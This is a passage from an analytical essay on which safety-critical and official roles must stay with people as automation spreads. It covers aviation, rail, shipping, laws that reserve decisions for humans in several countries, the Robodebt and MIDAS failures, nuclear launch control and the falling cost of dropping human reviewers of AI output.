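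Some results were more favourable to the proposal. The workload in uneventful flight was comfortable, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did normally. But the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment didn't test the hardest moment.

The study's main weakness is that manufacturers didn't give the researchers details of the systems they were developing. It therefore shows that no one has proved one-pilot cruising to be as safe, but leaves open whether it could be. Rutten and colleagues were still right to leave the burden of proof on the manufacturers, who had the missing information and would profit from the change. That profit may be modest, because the researchers expected little economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours.

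A second pilot is an imperfect safeguard, but so far nobody has shown that a cheaper one works as well. A defender of the proposal could point out that the two-pilot rule already leaves one pilot flying without the other's help at times. Airlines may let one pilot take a controlled rest of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit, and a pilot is alone whenever the other goes to the toilet. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used such an absence to lock the captain out and crash the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board. Having two pilots at the controls also did not save the Air France flight over the Atlantic.

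In June 2025, AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* reported that EASA wanted more research and new technology before going further. In *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, Dubois thought that advanced automation projects such as Airbus's DragonFly might stay at the research stage for years. As of December 2026, airliners still need two pilots.

### Freight trains and driverless metros

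After the long dispute over diesel firemen, American freight trains ended up with an engineer, who drives, and a conductor. The conductor keeps records of what each car carries, sets switches, helps watch for signals and walks back along the train when something breaks. That walk can be long, because some trains are over three kilometres long.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) first proposed a two-person minimum for train crews in 2016, though it admitted that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were less safe. In 2019, under a new administration, it withdrew the proposal and tried to override state laws on crew size. A federal appeals court threw out that decision in 2021. The FRA then issued a rule, in force from June 2024, that requires two people on most trains. Some small railways can keep one-person crews, and others can apply for permission to use them.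 Railways and their trade associations challenged the rule in court.

Opponents argue that the accident record doesn't support the rule. Most European freight trains have a single driver, and American railways have spent billions of dollars on positive train control, which brakes a train automatically if its driver is about to pass a stop signal or go too fast. Supporters answer that European trains are much shorter, and that automatic braking can't inspect a derailed tank car or move the rest of the train away from a fire.

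Both sides cite the disaster at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, where 47 people died in July 2013. A driver working alone parked an oil train on a slope for the night without setting enough handbrakes, and it later rolled into the town and exploded. Canadian investigators listed 18 causes and contributing factors, but could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the accident. Canada nevertheless required two people on trains carrying dangerous goods.

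Accident statistics are unlikely to settle the question soon. Suppose the railways that use one-person crews would have 15 accidents a year with two-person crews, and that removing the conductor adds 10 per cent, or 1.5 a year. Chance alone typically moves an annual count of 15 up or down by about four (√15 ≈ 3.9). Even if everything else stayed the same, it would take about 26 years to distinguish the extra accidents clearly from chance. Finding no difference in the data is therefore a weak argument for removing the conductor, though it isn't a reason to keep him.

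Metros have gone much further. Kobe opened a line with no staff on its trains in 1981, Lille followed in 1983, and dozens of cities now have such lines. Paris converted its oldest line, which carries several hundred thousand passengers a day, between 2011 and 2012. It first had to install doors along the edge of every platform to stop people from falling or jumping in front of trains.

Driverless train lines have a good but imperfect safety record. In 2019 a driverless train in Yokohama set off in the wrong direction because of a broken wire and hit the buffers, injuring 14 people. A driver would probably have noticed at once. Still, the lines' decades of service in many cities are some of the best evidence that a system can work without a human role once the rest of it has been adjusted. Staff still watch from control rooms, deal with breakdowns and help passengers.

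A driverless metro's success is weak evidence that a freight train can cross roads, forests and farmland without a crew. Rio Tinto's iron-ore railway in the Pilbara, in Western Australia, is a closer comparison. Since 2019 the mining company has run trains about 2.4 kilometres long there with nobody on board and supervisors in Perth, some 1,500 kilometres away. So great length and weight don't by themselves require a crew. But Rio Tinto owns the railway, few people live near it, and iron ore isn't explosive. An American railway that wanted to copy it would do best to start with a similarly isolated line.

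### A master for a ship without a crew

Under international rules, ships must carry enough qualified people to operate safely and must keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing". The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has been writing a code for ships that sail with a small crew or none. Its timetable called for a voluntary version in May 2026 and a mandatory one in force from January 2032.

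Negotiators at the International Maritime Organization agreed early on that every autonomous ship should have a human master, however advanced its systems. The master doesn't have to be on board but must be able to intervene. Each ship may have only one master at a time, though one master might be responsible for several ships under certain conditions. This keeps a person accountable for each ship. Whether that person can also exercise judgement depends on details such as the number of ships, because a master in charge of ten can't do much if three of them are in trouble in the same storm.

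The accidents that ships' crews prevent rarely produce a report. They are therefore left out when supporters of autonomous ships point out, as they often do, that human error plays a part in most accidents at sea. Krzysztof Wróbel, Jakub Montewka and Pentti Kujala tried to allow for this in 2017 by going through 100 past accidents and asking how each might have gone with nobody on board. They judged that collisions and groundings would probably become less common, but that fires and similar emergencies could do much more damage with no crew to fight them. Their study is useful because it treats steering the ship and looking after it as separate jobs, but it should carry limited weight because it relied on expert judgement about ships that didn't exist yet.

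The container ship Dali lost power on its way out of Baltimore on 26 March 2024 and hit a bridge about four minutes later. Its crew and the harbour pilots couldn't restore control in time, but a pilot's warning reached the police, who stopped traffic just before the bridge fell. Six men repairing the road died, and many more people would probably have died without the warning. A remote captain could have given the same warning, but only if the power failure hadn't also cut the connection to the ship.

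Short, regular routes are the natural place to start automating ships. The Norwegian company Yara commissioned an electric container ship, the Yara Birkeland, to sail by itself along a few miles of sheltered coast. It entered service in 2022 with a crew on board while its owners tested the automation. If it broke down, a tug could reach it quickly, whereas a ship in the middle of the Pacific might wait for days.

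### What makes a role removable

These cases differ in how much the surroundings vary, what happens if the system stops, how long a person has to act, and whether anyone can do the work by hand.

| Role | Surroundings | If the system stops | Time for a person to act | Work by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid operator | Open to weather and attack | Blackout | Seconds in a collapse, hours in recovery | Possible with crews and local switches |
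| Operator of an older reactor | Mostly closed | Core still needs cooling | Minutes to days | Possible if pumps and power remain |
| Operator of a self-reliant reactor | Mostly closed | Core cools itself | Long | Rarely needed |
| Second pilot in cruise | Open | Aircraft cannot stop | Seconds to minutes | Possible |
| Conductor on a freight train | Open | Usually safe, but blocks the line | Minutes to hours | Needed for inspections and repairs |
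| Metro driver | Closed by tunnels and platform doors | Usually safe | Minutes | Staff can come to the train |
| Ship's crew on the open sea | Open | Ship drifts | Minutes to days | Needed for fires and repairs |

Most of these cases fit Bainbridge's rule that a practised human is needed only where a system can't simply be shut down and there is still time to act. A metro train that detects something odd can brake and wait, so its software doesn't have to identify the cause. A closed environment also helps, because fewer odd things can happen there. The Pilbara railway isn't fully closed, but its trains can also stop when something odd happens.

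If help can wait for hours, the people who provide it don't have to be there when the trouble starts. Ukraine's crews, for example, were not stationed in the substations. A railway might similarly replace some conductors with repair workers who drive to broken-down trains, as long as roads run close enough to the track. The case for keeping someone on the spot is strongest when an emergency lasts from several seconds to perhaps an hour and nobody else can get there, as on an airliner over the Atlantic or in the first hour of a fire at sea.

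When the failures a role guards against are rare, its value is harder to judge but no greater. Judging it requires estimates of how often the person would be needed, how much harm they would prevent, and what else their salary could buy. People sometimes skip these estimates and say that the one day the person is needed will justify all the others. That may be true of a grid controller, who could shorten a blackout affecting millions, but people could say the same of a driver on every metro train. Platform doors protect metro passengers every day, while few drivers could stop a train for someone who falls a few metres in front of it.

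## Which decisions do courts and governments keep for people?

Laws reserve official decisions for people mainly because the decisions involve discretion, seriously affect somebody, come from a system that the government rates as high-impact, or belong by their nature to the state. None of these grounds requires evidence that people decide better than software, so a law can reserve a decision that software makes well and allow software to make one that it makes badly.

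The four grounds can lead to different answers in the same case. Suppose a housing benefit stops when a claimant's monthly income passes €1,500, but the office may keep paying if stopping would cause hardship. A claimant earned €1,560 last month by working overtime and spent the money on her father's funeral. Software can compare 1,560 with 1,500, but a person still has to decide whether the funeral counts as hardship and, if it does, whether to pay her.

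### Discretion in Germany and Finland

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities issue some decisions entirely by machine. The text in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* requires that a legal provision permit the automation and that the decision involve neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has a margin of assessment if it may judge whether the facts meet a vague condition, such as whether an exam answer deserves a pass, and the courts will correct only serious mistakes. Germany's broadcasting fee is a typical candidate for automation, and *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets broadcasters issue fee notices by machine if there is neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

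The office in the example "may" keep paying, so it has discretion, and section 35a would require an official to decide. If the law instead required payment in cases of hardship, the decision would take just as much judgement, but section 35a would no longer clearly reserve it for a person, so the claimant might have less protection. This is because German courts usually decide for themselves what a vague word like "hardship" means, which leaves the authority no margin of assessment.

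Most German benefits fall under a different law. Guckelberger (2024) explains in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that tax and social law allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. A letter about the funeral ought to be such a reason, especially since the duty to investigate the facts also applies to automated procedures, as *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht* notes. But a claimant who has never heard of the hardship exception may not write such a letter.

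Finland's rules, in force since May 2023, divide the work more finely. An authority may automate a decision if the case needs no individual consideration, or if an official has already given it that consideration. An official could therefore decide that the funeral caused hardship and leave the software to calculate the payment. The software must follow rules that people wrote in advance, which in practice excludes systems that learn their own rules from data. Someone who gets an unfavourable automated decision can ask for a free review, which a person must carry out. Dividing the work this way seems better than reserving the whole file for an official, because she spends her time only on the part that needs her judgement.

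### Effects on the person in the EU and Britain

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and cases where a law authorises the automation with suitable safeguards. Refusing a benefit has legal effects, so a benefits office would need such a law before its software could refuse a claim without human involvement.

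The word "solely" leaves the loophole that Green identified, because an authority can add an official who merely signs the decision. The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this loophole in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If SCHUFA's argument had succeeded, the woman would have had no way to get an explanation, because the lender didn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to tell her.

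Suppose a benefits office buys software that scores hardship from 0 to 100, and officials refuse nearly everyone who scores below 20. Under the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling, the score could count as the decision even though an official signs each refusal. The court didn't say how strongly officials must rely on the score for this to apply, and a low rate of overrides wouldn't prove strong reliance. Planted test cases, like those used in airport screening, would be better evidence of how much officials rely on the score.

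Britain, by contrast, has since loosened its rules through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces Article 22 with a general permission to automate significant decisions. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so a token signature shouldn't exempt an organisation from these duties.

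A British office could therefore refuse the claimant by machine and offer her a human review afterwards. That is quicker for the many people whose cases are simple, but it relies on the others to complain. Cigna expected few patients to appeal against its batch refusals, and people who have just lost their housing money may be no more likely to appeal. If the claimant's hardship came from an illness, the software would probably need her health data, and the stricter limits would apply.

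### Impact levels in Canada

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since 2019, sorts systems into levels by their likely impact. A department answers a questionnaire about a system's purpose, its data and the people it affects. The system's score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines its level.

| Level | Score | Likely effects | Who may make the final decision |
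|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Minor, brief and reversible | Software |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software |
| III | 51–75% | Serious, lasting and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very serious and permanent | A person |

A month without benefit is usually reversible, which suggests Level II, but an eviction is not. The department rates the whole system rather than each claim, so a claimant about to lose her home gets the procedure designed for a typical claimant. A department can also deduct 15 per cent from the score if it has taken enough precautions, such as consulting outsiders and testing for bias. These precautions make mistakes less likely, but they don't make an eviction easier to undo. A system that scored 55 per cent would still fall below 50 after the deduction, and software could then make the final decision.

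The directive's main strength is that it makes a department think about the harm before it builds anything. It also lets departments divide work sensibly between software and people. Canada's immigration department, for example, lets software find some routine visitor-visa applicants eligible, but only an officer can refuse an applicant.

### Work that belongs to the American state

US federal law has long defined an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. Commanding troops, conducting foreign relations and directing criminal investigations all qualify, as does work that requires discretion in applying government authority. Collecting information and giving advice generally don't qualify.

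Officials developed this doctrine to decide what private contractors may do. If the federal government ran the benefit, a contractor could collect the claimant's payslips, but a federal employee would have to make the hardship decision. A similar rule for food stamps requires civil servants hired on merit to certify that households qualify. In 1997 the Clinton administration relied on this kind of rule to stop Texas from handing such decisions to private companies.

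Neither rule clearly prevents a civil servant from letting software decide. The doctrine is still relevant to AI because governments buy most of their software from companies, and a company that chooses the cut-off for "hardship" is making something close to policy. But the function formally remains governmental if a civil servant signs off on each decision, even if they follow the company's score every time.

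| Ground | Income below the limit | Income over the limit, hardship claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion, Germany's section 35a | Software may pay if a law permits it | An official decides |
| Discretion, Finland | Software may pay | An official judges the hardship and software may do the rest |
| Effect, EU Article 22 | Software needs a law with safeguards | The same |
| Effect, Britain | Software may pay | Software may refuse, with human review on request and stricter limits for health data |
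| Impact, Canada | Depends on the system's level | The same |
| Nature of the state, US | Officials may use software | A public employee decides, perhaps with software |

### What happened when officials stopped checking

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2016, compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual tax records. Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, and at its busiest the new system sent roughly that many letters in a week. If people didn't supply their fortnightly earnings, the software spread their annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from that.

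For example, a woman might be out of work and claiming benefits for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then find a job and earn A$2,000 in each of the other 13. She reports everything correctly. Averaging her income over the year makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including A$13,000 while she was on benefits, so the system sends her a demand to repay money she was entitled to.

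Early on, the government accepted that about one letter in five led to no debt. That figure understates the problem, because many people couldn't find payslips from years before and paid anyway. More seriously, averages alone could not legally establish a debt, as the government conceded in court in November 2019. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had wrongly demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, and had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and also paid A$112 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. A royal commission, which called the scheme "crude and cruel", heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

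People had caught the error. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law. In March 2017, members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals began ruling that averages could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed, which would have produced a public ruling, nor changed the method, so each decision helped only the person who had complained. Putting an official back on every file would have achieved little if she had to use the same average. The scheme needed someone with the power to reject the method and make that decision binding.

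Michigan's MIDAS system made automated fraud accusations from 2013 to 2015. It sent questionnaires to people whose records didn't match, often through online accounts they no longer used, and treated silence as evidence of fraud. In some cases it also spread a person's earnings evenly across a period, as Robodebt did. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment.

The 93 per cent error rate for automated accusations came from an early review of about 22,000 cases. A fuller review in 2017 found that 85 per cent of 40,195 automated accusations were wrong, as were 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which an employee had taken part. In total, about 44,000 accusations were wrong. The state refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to a further $20 million settlement after Michigan's Supreme Court let victims seek damages.

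Michigan's legislature responded by barring the agency from finding fraud based solely on a discrepancy flagged by a computer. An employee must now examine the facts first. The rule is worth having, but about 10,000 of the wrong accusations already involved an employee. The law would protect claimants better if it also specified the evidence needed to prove fraud.

### Judges in India, payment orders in Germany

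India's courts have a backlog of over 56 million cases, according to rawveg (2026) in *Fifty-Seven Million Cases*. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would nevertheless keep AI "strictly subservient" to human judgement in every court and tribunal. The regulations were still a draft in late November, when a former Chief Justice suggested further changes, according to Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges*.

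Under the draft regulations proposed by India's Supreme Court, courts may use AI for scheduling, legal research, translation and transcription, with officers checking much of the output. AI may advise a judge on a verdict or sentence, but the judge must evaluate the question independently. Nobody may use AI to score a defendant's risk of absconding or reoffending, or to judge whether a witness is credible, and no authority can relax these bans. Hindustan Times' *What Supreme Court's proposed regulations for AI use in courts mean* (2026) contrasts the bans with practice in places where courts already use algorithms to assess bail risks.

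The ban on risk scores is the most debatable part. In the American city that Angelova and colleagues studied, most bail judges made worse predictions than the algorithm when they overrode it. About three-quarters of India's prisoners are awaiting trial, so a good score might help judges release many people who pose little danger. But a score based on Indian police records could reproduce prejudice against particular castes or religions, and nobody has shown that the American result would hold in India. A ban makes sense until someone has tested a score on Indian cases, but a permanent ban would leave no reason to run the test.

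Other parts of the draft are less strict. An officer who uses an AI tool must take reasonable care to verify its output, but may skip verification by recording a reason in writing. Skipping it is risky in legal research. The former Chief Justice, D. Y. Chandrachud, described a trial court that relied on four Supreme Court judgments that did not exist, and a tribunal that attributed invented passages to real judgments. He thought a person could catch a non-existent case in 30 seconds, but that no casual check would catch an invented paragraph in a real judgment. Administrative tools that a court secretariat certifies as reliable also need no verification before each use. The draft classifies scheduling as administrative, but a later place in the queue can keep someone awaiting trial in jail for months longer.

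German courts automate much more in one narrow area. A creditor can apply for a payment order to recover a debt, and if the form is complete, a computer can issue the order without a judge or court officer examining the application. The courts handle millions of these applications a year. Each order carries a notice that the court has not checked whether the creditor is owed anything. The debtor has two weeks to object, without giving reasons, and an objection can send the dispute to an ordinary court. If the debtor does nothing, the creditor can get an enforceable order, which the debtor then has another two weeks to challenge.

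The German procedure looks uncomfortably like Robodebt, since an unchecked claim can become a debt if the person doesn't respond. The main difference is that in Germany, one tick on a form obliges the creditor to justify the claim before a judge, whereas people in Australia had to disprove the government's figure with old payslips. Automation of this kind is easier to defend when objecting takes little effort and puts the burden of proof back on whoever wants the money, though it still fails people who don't open their post.

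### Dismissal in California and whole sectors in Russia

Employers can do as much harm as officials, and California has extended a similar protection to their staff. Governor Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline a worker, as the California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) explains. It adds further duties when an employer relies "primarily" on one, which the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) sets out:

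- A person must corroborate the decision, and if she can't, the employer may not use the output.
- The employer must tell the worker in writing that it relied mainly on software, that a person corroborated the output, and whom to contact.
- The worker can ask for a description of the personal data that the system used.

Under California's "No Robo Bosses Act", a reviewer may corroborate software's output with the information underlying it, instead of using personnel files or interviews with witnesses. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) overstates this requirement by reporting that the reviewer must bring her own evidence. Suppose software recommends firing a delivery driver because his van stood still for 40 minutes. His manager checks the location data, sees that the van did stand still, and corroborates the decision. Unless she asks him, she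 won't learn that the police had closed the road.

The word "primarily" also lets employers argue that the software was only one of several factors. The Act is narrower than the version Newsom vetoed in 2025, which would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. The written notice is still valuable, because a worker who doesn't know that software was involved has no reason to challenge it.

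In February 2026 the regional news site pln-pskov.ru reported that Russian ministers wanted a forthcoming AI law to guarantee people the decisive role in healthcare, the courts, education and public safety. Experts it cited accepted the need for control but thought it impractical to ban AI from making any decisions or to check every output.

Listing sectors is simple and fits the public's sense of where the dangers lie, but the list covers a hospital's appointment system and seems to leave out a pension refusal. A "decisive role" could also mean anything from examining a patient to signing a batch of reports. In public safety, the rule's value would depend heavily on whether officials are free to disagree with their superiors as well as with the machine.

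### Nuclear launch

The decision to launch nuclear weapons would stay with people on all four grounds. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time the two countries' leaders had said so together, but it was a political statement with no means of verification. The US defence authorisation act for 2025, signed a month later, makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The provision doesn't create a criminal prohibition or require anyone else to agree with the president.

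Supporters of these commitments usually cite what happened on the night of 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a warning centre near Moscow when satellites reported one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, because he didn't trust the new system and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar later detected no missiles, and investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

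Petrov couldn't launch the weapons himself, and Soviet leaders might well have waited even if he had reported an attack. He also admitted later that he hadn't been sure. We can't tell from one lucky judgement how often people in his position would be right, but his case does show that human judgement is useful between the sensors and the commander. The 2024 statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. If software filters the warnings and estimates the odds of an attack, a president with ten minutes to decide may keep full legal control but have only the software's output to rely on.

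The best reason to automate nuclear retaliation would be that an attack could destroy the leadership before it responds. Submarines that can survive a first strike largely remove that need for speed, and waiting does far less harm than retaliating because a warning system mistook sunlight for missiles.

### Where each line fails

A legislature can remove discretion so that a decision can be automated. If it replaced "hardship" with "funeral costs above €1,000 in the past 60 days", the claimant's case would no longer need an official. The new rule might be fairer between people with funerals to pay for, because the result would no longer depend on the official's mood, but it would not help someone whose roof had fallen in. Even cases with no legal discretion can require a lot of judgement about facts, such as whether two flatmates are living as a couple. Robodebt might have passed a test based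 only on discretion, because whether someone owes a debt is a question of fact and arithmetic. Germany also requires a law permitting the automation, which would have been a bigger obstacle.

Rules based on effects protect people only after someone has judged that a human played too small a part in the decision. The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to get round the law by adding a token reviewer, but a claimant still has to find out how much the reviewer relied on the score. Impact levels avoid that difficulty by setting the procedure beforehand, but they let the department that wants the system rate how dangerous it is. The American doctrine covers state power, so it wouldn't help someone harmed by a credit bureau or private employer.

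All four also depend on technical choices that legislators rarely see. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had a language model sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups. Their accuracy ranged only from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent, yet 24.3 per cent of the questions got different labels depending on the set-up. For 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same label, but it differed from the human coders' label, so comparing the set-ups would not have exposed those errors.

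Yorke also applied one rule for sending doubtful answers to a person. With the same threshold, the rule flagged 0.9 per cent of answers in one set-up and 41 per cent in another. Yorke's task, sorting parliamentary questions, is much less serious than refusing a benefit, and the confidence scores were crude. But if a law reserved "doubtful cases" for officials, a technician's choice of set-up could similarly determine whether officials saw about 11 or about 490 of 1,200 claims.

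## Can reserved roles survive cost and competition?

A law can reserve a decision for a person, but someone has to keep paying that person while the machines they work alongside get cheaper. This gives the employer a growing reason to shorten the person's reviews or find a way around them. Professions, by contrast, are tempted to keep reserved roles whether or not they do any good, because the roles bring in income.

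### What a reviewer adds to the bill

The median American claims adjuster, examiner or investigator earned $37.50 an hour in May 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). At that wage, a six-minute review costs $3.75, before benefits and office costs. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the median price of a million tokens, the word fragments AI companies charge for, at about $30 in early 2023 and under $0.50 in early 2026. If the software uses 100,000 tokens on each claim, those prices work out to about $3 a claim in early 2023 and under $0.05 in early 2026.

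| Price per million tokens | Machine's cost per claim | Reviewer's cost per claim | Reviewer's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $3.00 | $3.75 | 56% |
| $5 | $0.50 | $3.75 | 88% |
| $0.50 | $0.05 | $3.75 | 99% |

The reviewer costs $3.75 per claim in every row. If she still prevents more than that in harm, she is still worth employing. But dropping her would have cut a company's costs by a little over half in 2023, and would cut them by 99 per cent now.

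Companies' AI bills may not fall as fast as prices, because companies can respond to lower prices by using far more AI. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year for the best-value models, and more slowly across all models. But in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that one software company's monthly spending on an AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Its spending on the tool for each piece of work rose more than tenfold.

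Better software also reduces the benefit of each $3.75 review. Suppose a company pays the reviewer from the earlier example $37,500 to check 10,000 claims. She catches half of the machine's errors and wrongly changes 2 per cent of its correct outputs. Each error she removes, on balance, costs the company $117 if the machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time and $625 if it is wrong 5 per cent of the time. At 1 per cent, which is below her break-even error rate, she adds more errors than she removes.

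The obvious way to save money is to have people review only the doubtful cases. Chatrath and colleagues calculate the cost per case by multiplying the cost of a review by the share of cases reviewed, then adding the machine's cost. At a reliability target of 76 per cent, people would review 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's cases, which would add $1.11 per case if each review cost $3.75. Reviews by clinicians would cost more. At a target of 85 per cent, all 16 AI systems had to send more than 90 per cent of cases to a person.

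Part of that jump comes from the method. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers get 90 per cent of cases right, and to be safe they aimed five points above each target. A target of 85 per cent therefore meant aiming for 90 per cent, the most the reviewers could achieve. An organisation that needs high reliability may do better to train its reviewers than to send them more cases.

### When output doubles

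In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks. Among the 802 developers in the study, the average active developer was producing 44 pull requests a month by April 2026, up from 21 in early 2025. Other things changed too, so the study's more cautious estimate is that AI raised output by about 46 per cent.

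The company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |

For every 100 changes before, there were about 310 afterwards. The number that a reviewer commented on rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more reviewing. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

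The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so the company did not obviously suffer. Human review may have been catching little that automated checks would miss, or reversals may be too crude a measure, because they leave out security holes, outages and code that nobody understands well enough to repair. He and colleagues claim only evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. They studied one company that was unusually keen on AI, and software changes are easier to undo than decisions such as evictions.

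Reviewers also use AI to keep up. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of the developers surveyed had used it to understand the changes they were reviewing. This saves time, but a reviewer who relies on one language model's summary of another's code loses much of her independent information. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in open-source AI projects, human review was typically 8.1 percentage points less common for changes made with AI than for others. The gap disappeared once the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for most of it.

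*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes a formality when reviewers keep getting more cases than they can handle. Sorting the cases first doesn't fully solve this, because people who sort them use up review time, and an AI that sorts them may make the mistakes the review was meant to catch. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, goes further, arguing that general-purpose AI can deliver the automation it promises only if oversight is relaxed, so nobody can have both the full savings and full safety.

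That is true if people must carefully review everything, but it is too pessimistic about partial review. A clinician who properly checks 60 well-chosen prescriptions can prevent more harm than one who glances at 400. But a law that reserves a decision for people should specify what happens when volume rises. It could cap the number of decisions an office may issue per reviewer, much as American rules cap the slides that a cervical screener may read. At 60 claims each a day, 17 reviewers could issue 1,020 decisions. If applications doubled, the office would have to hire people, let applicants wait or openly ask to review a smaller share. Without such a rule, the office will probably spend less time on each claim, because outsiders are least likely to notice that.

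### Rivals who drop the reviewer

Suppose reviewing a claim costs $3.75 and prevents $10 of harm on average. Society is better off with the review. But if most victims never find out what happened or never sue, the company may bear only a fifth of the harm. Dropping the reviewer then saves it $3.75 and costs it $2. More generally, a company gains by dropping her when

h > sD

where h is the cost of the review, D is the harm it prevents and s is the share of that harm the company would have to pay for. Competitors who keep their reviewers must then charge more or earn less.

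*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of the whole economy on a similar conflict. In its model, computing power keeps making tasks cheaper to automate, while the cost of verifying the results depends on human time. Machines can therefore do more and more work that people can't afford to check. Each company has a reason to release this work anyway, and hidden damage builds up. The paper doesn't measure how much unchecked work companies release. It may also underestimate how far sampling and better records could reduce the cost of checking, though it rightly warns that AI used to verify other AI may have the same blind spots.

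States compete as well. Utah was the first American state to let AI renew prescriptions, as Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported, and others are following. A state that requires a physician may lose investment, but it can still protect its own residents, since patients must confirm they are in Utah to use the service. Countries face similar pressure. The European Commission presented its proposal to delay the AI Act's high-risk duties as part of a drive to cut costs for European business.

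Competition matters most for work that can move abroad. An insurer can send its claims to another country for processing, but a criminal trial has to take place in a court with jurisdiction, and Spain can't outsource its grid control room to the cheapest foreign bidder. A rule that applies to every competitor also removes much of the pressure. European airlines all have to pay for a second pilot, so none can undercut the others by flying with one.

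### Licences, incomes and people who go without

In a 2013 paper, the economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated that 29 per cent of American workers needed a government licence for their job, and that licensed workers earned about 18 per cent more than otherwise similar workers. Some of the difference may reflect skill that the survey didn't measure. But if a licence keeps competitors out, its holders have a financial reason to defend it, even if they believe it protects the public.

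Some of the most relevant evidence concerns nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training. Some American states let them prescribe independently, while others require a physician's involvement, much as a state might require a physician to oversee AI. Kleiner and colleagues found in 2016 that stricter limits on their prescribing raised the price of a child's check-up by 3 to 16 per cent, but found no sign that the limits affected infant mortality or malpractice premiums. Physicians also earned more under the stricter rules. In 2019 Diane Alexander and Molly Schnell found that independent prescribing by nurse practitioners improved mental health and reduced suicides, mainly where doctors were scarce.

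Licences can also save lives. Mark Anderson and colleagues found that requiring midwives to have a licence in early twentieth-century America cut deaths among mothers by roughly 7 per cent. In emergency departments for American veterans, David Chan and Yiqun Chen found in 2022 that nurse practitioners' patients had about 20 per cent more preventable hospital admissions than physicians' patients. These results are compatible with Alexander and Schnell's, because a physician may treat patients better than a nurse does, while a nurse is much better than nobody.

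The same comparison applies to AI. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* lists cost and clinician shortages among the obstacles to renewing a prescription. Doctronic charged $4 per AI renewal when the pilot began, according to Medical Economics (2026). Its *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* page now lists AI renewals as free and a video visit with a physician at $39 or the patient's insurance copayment.

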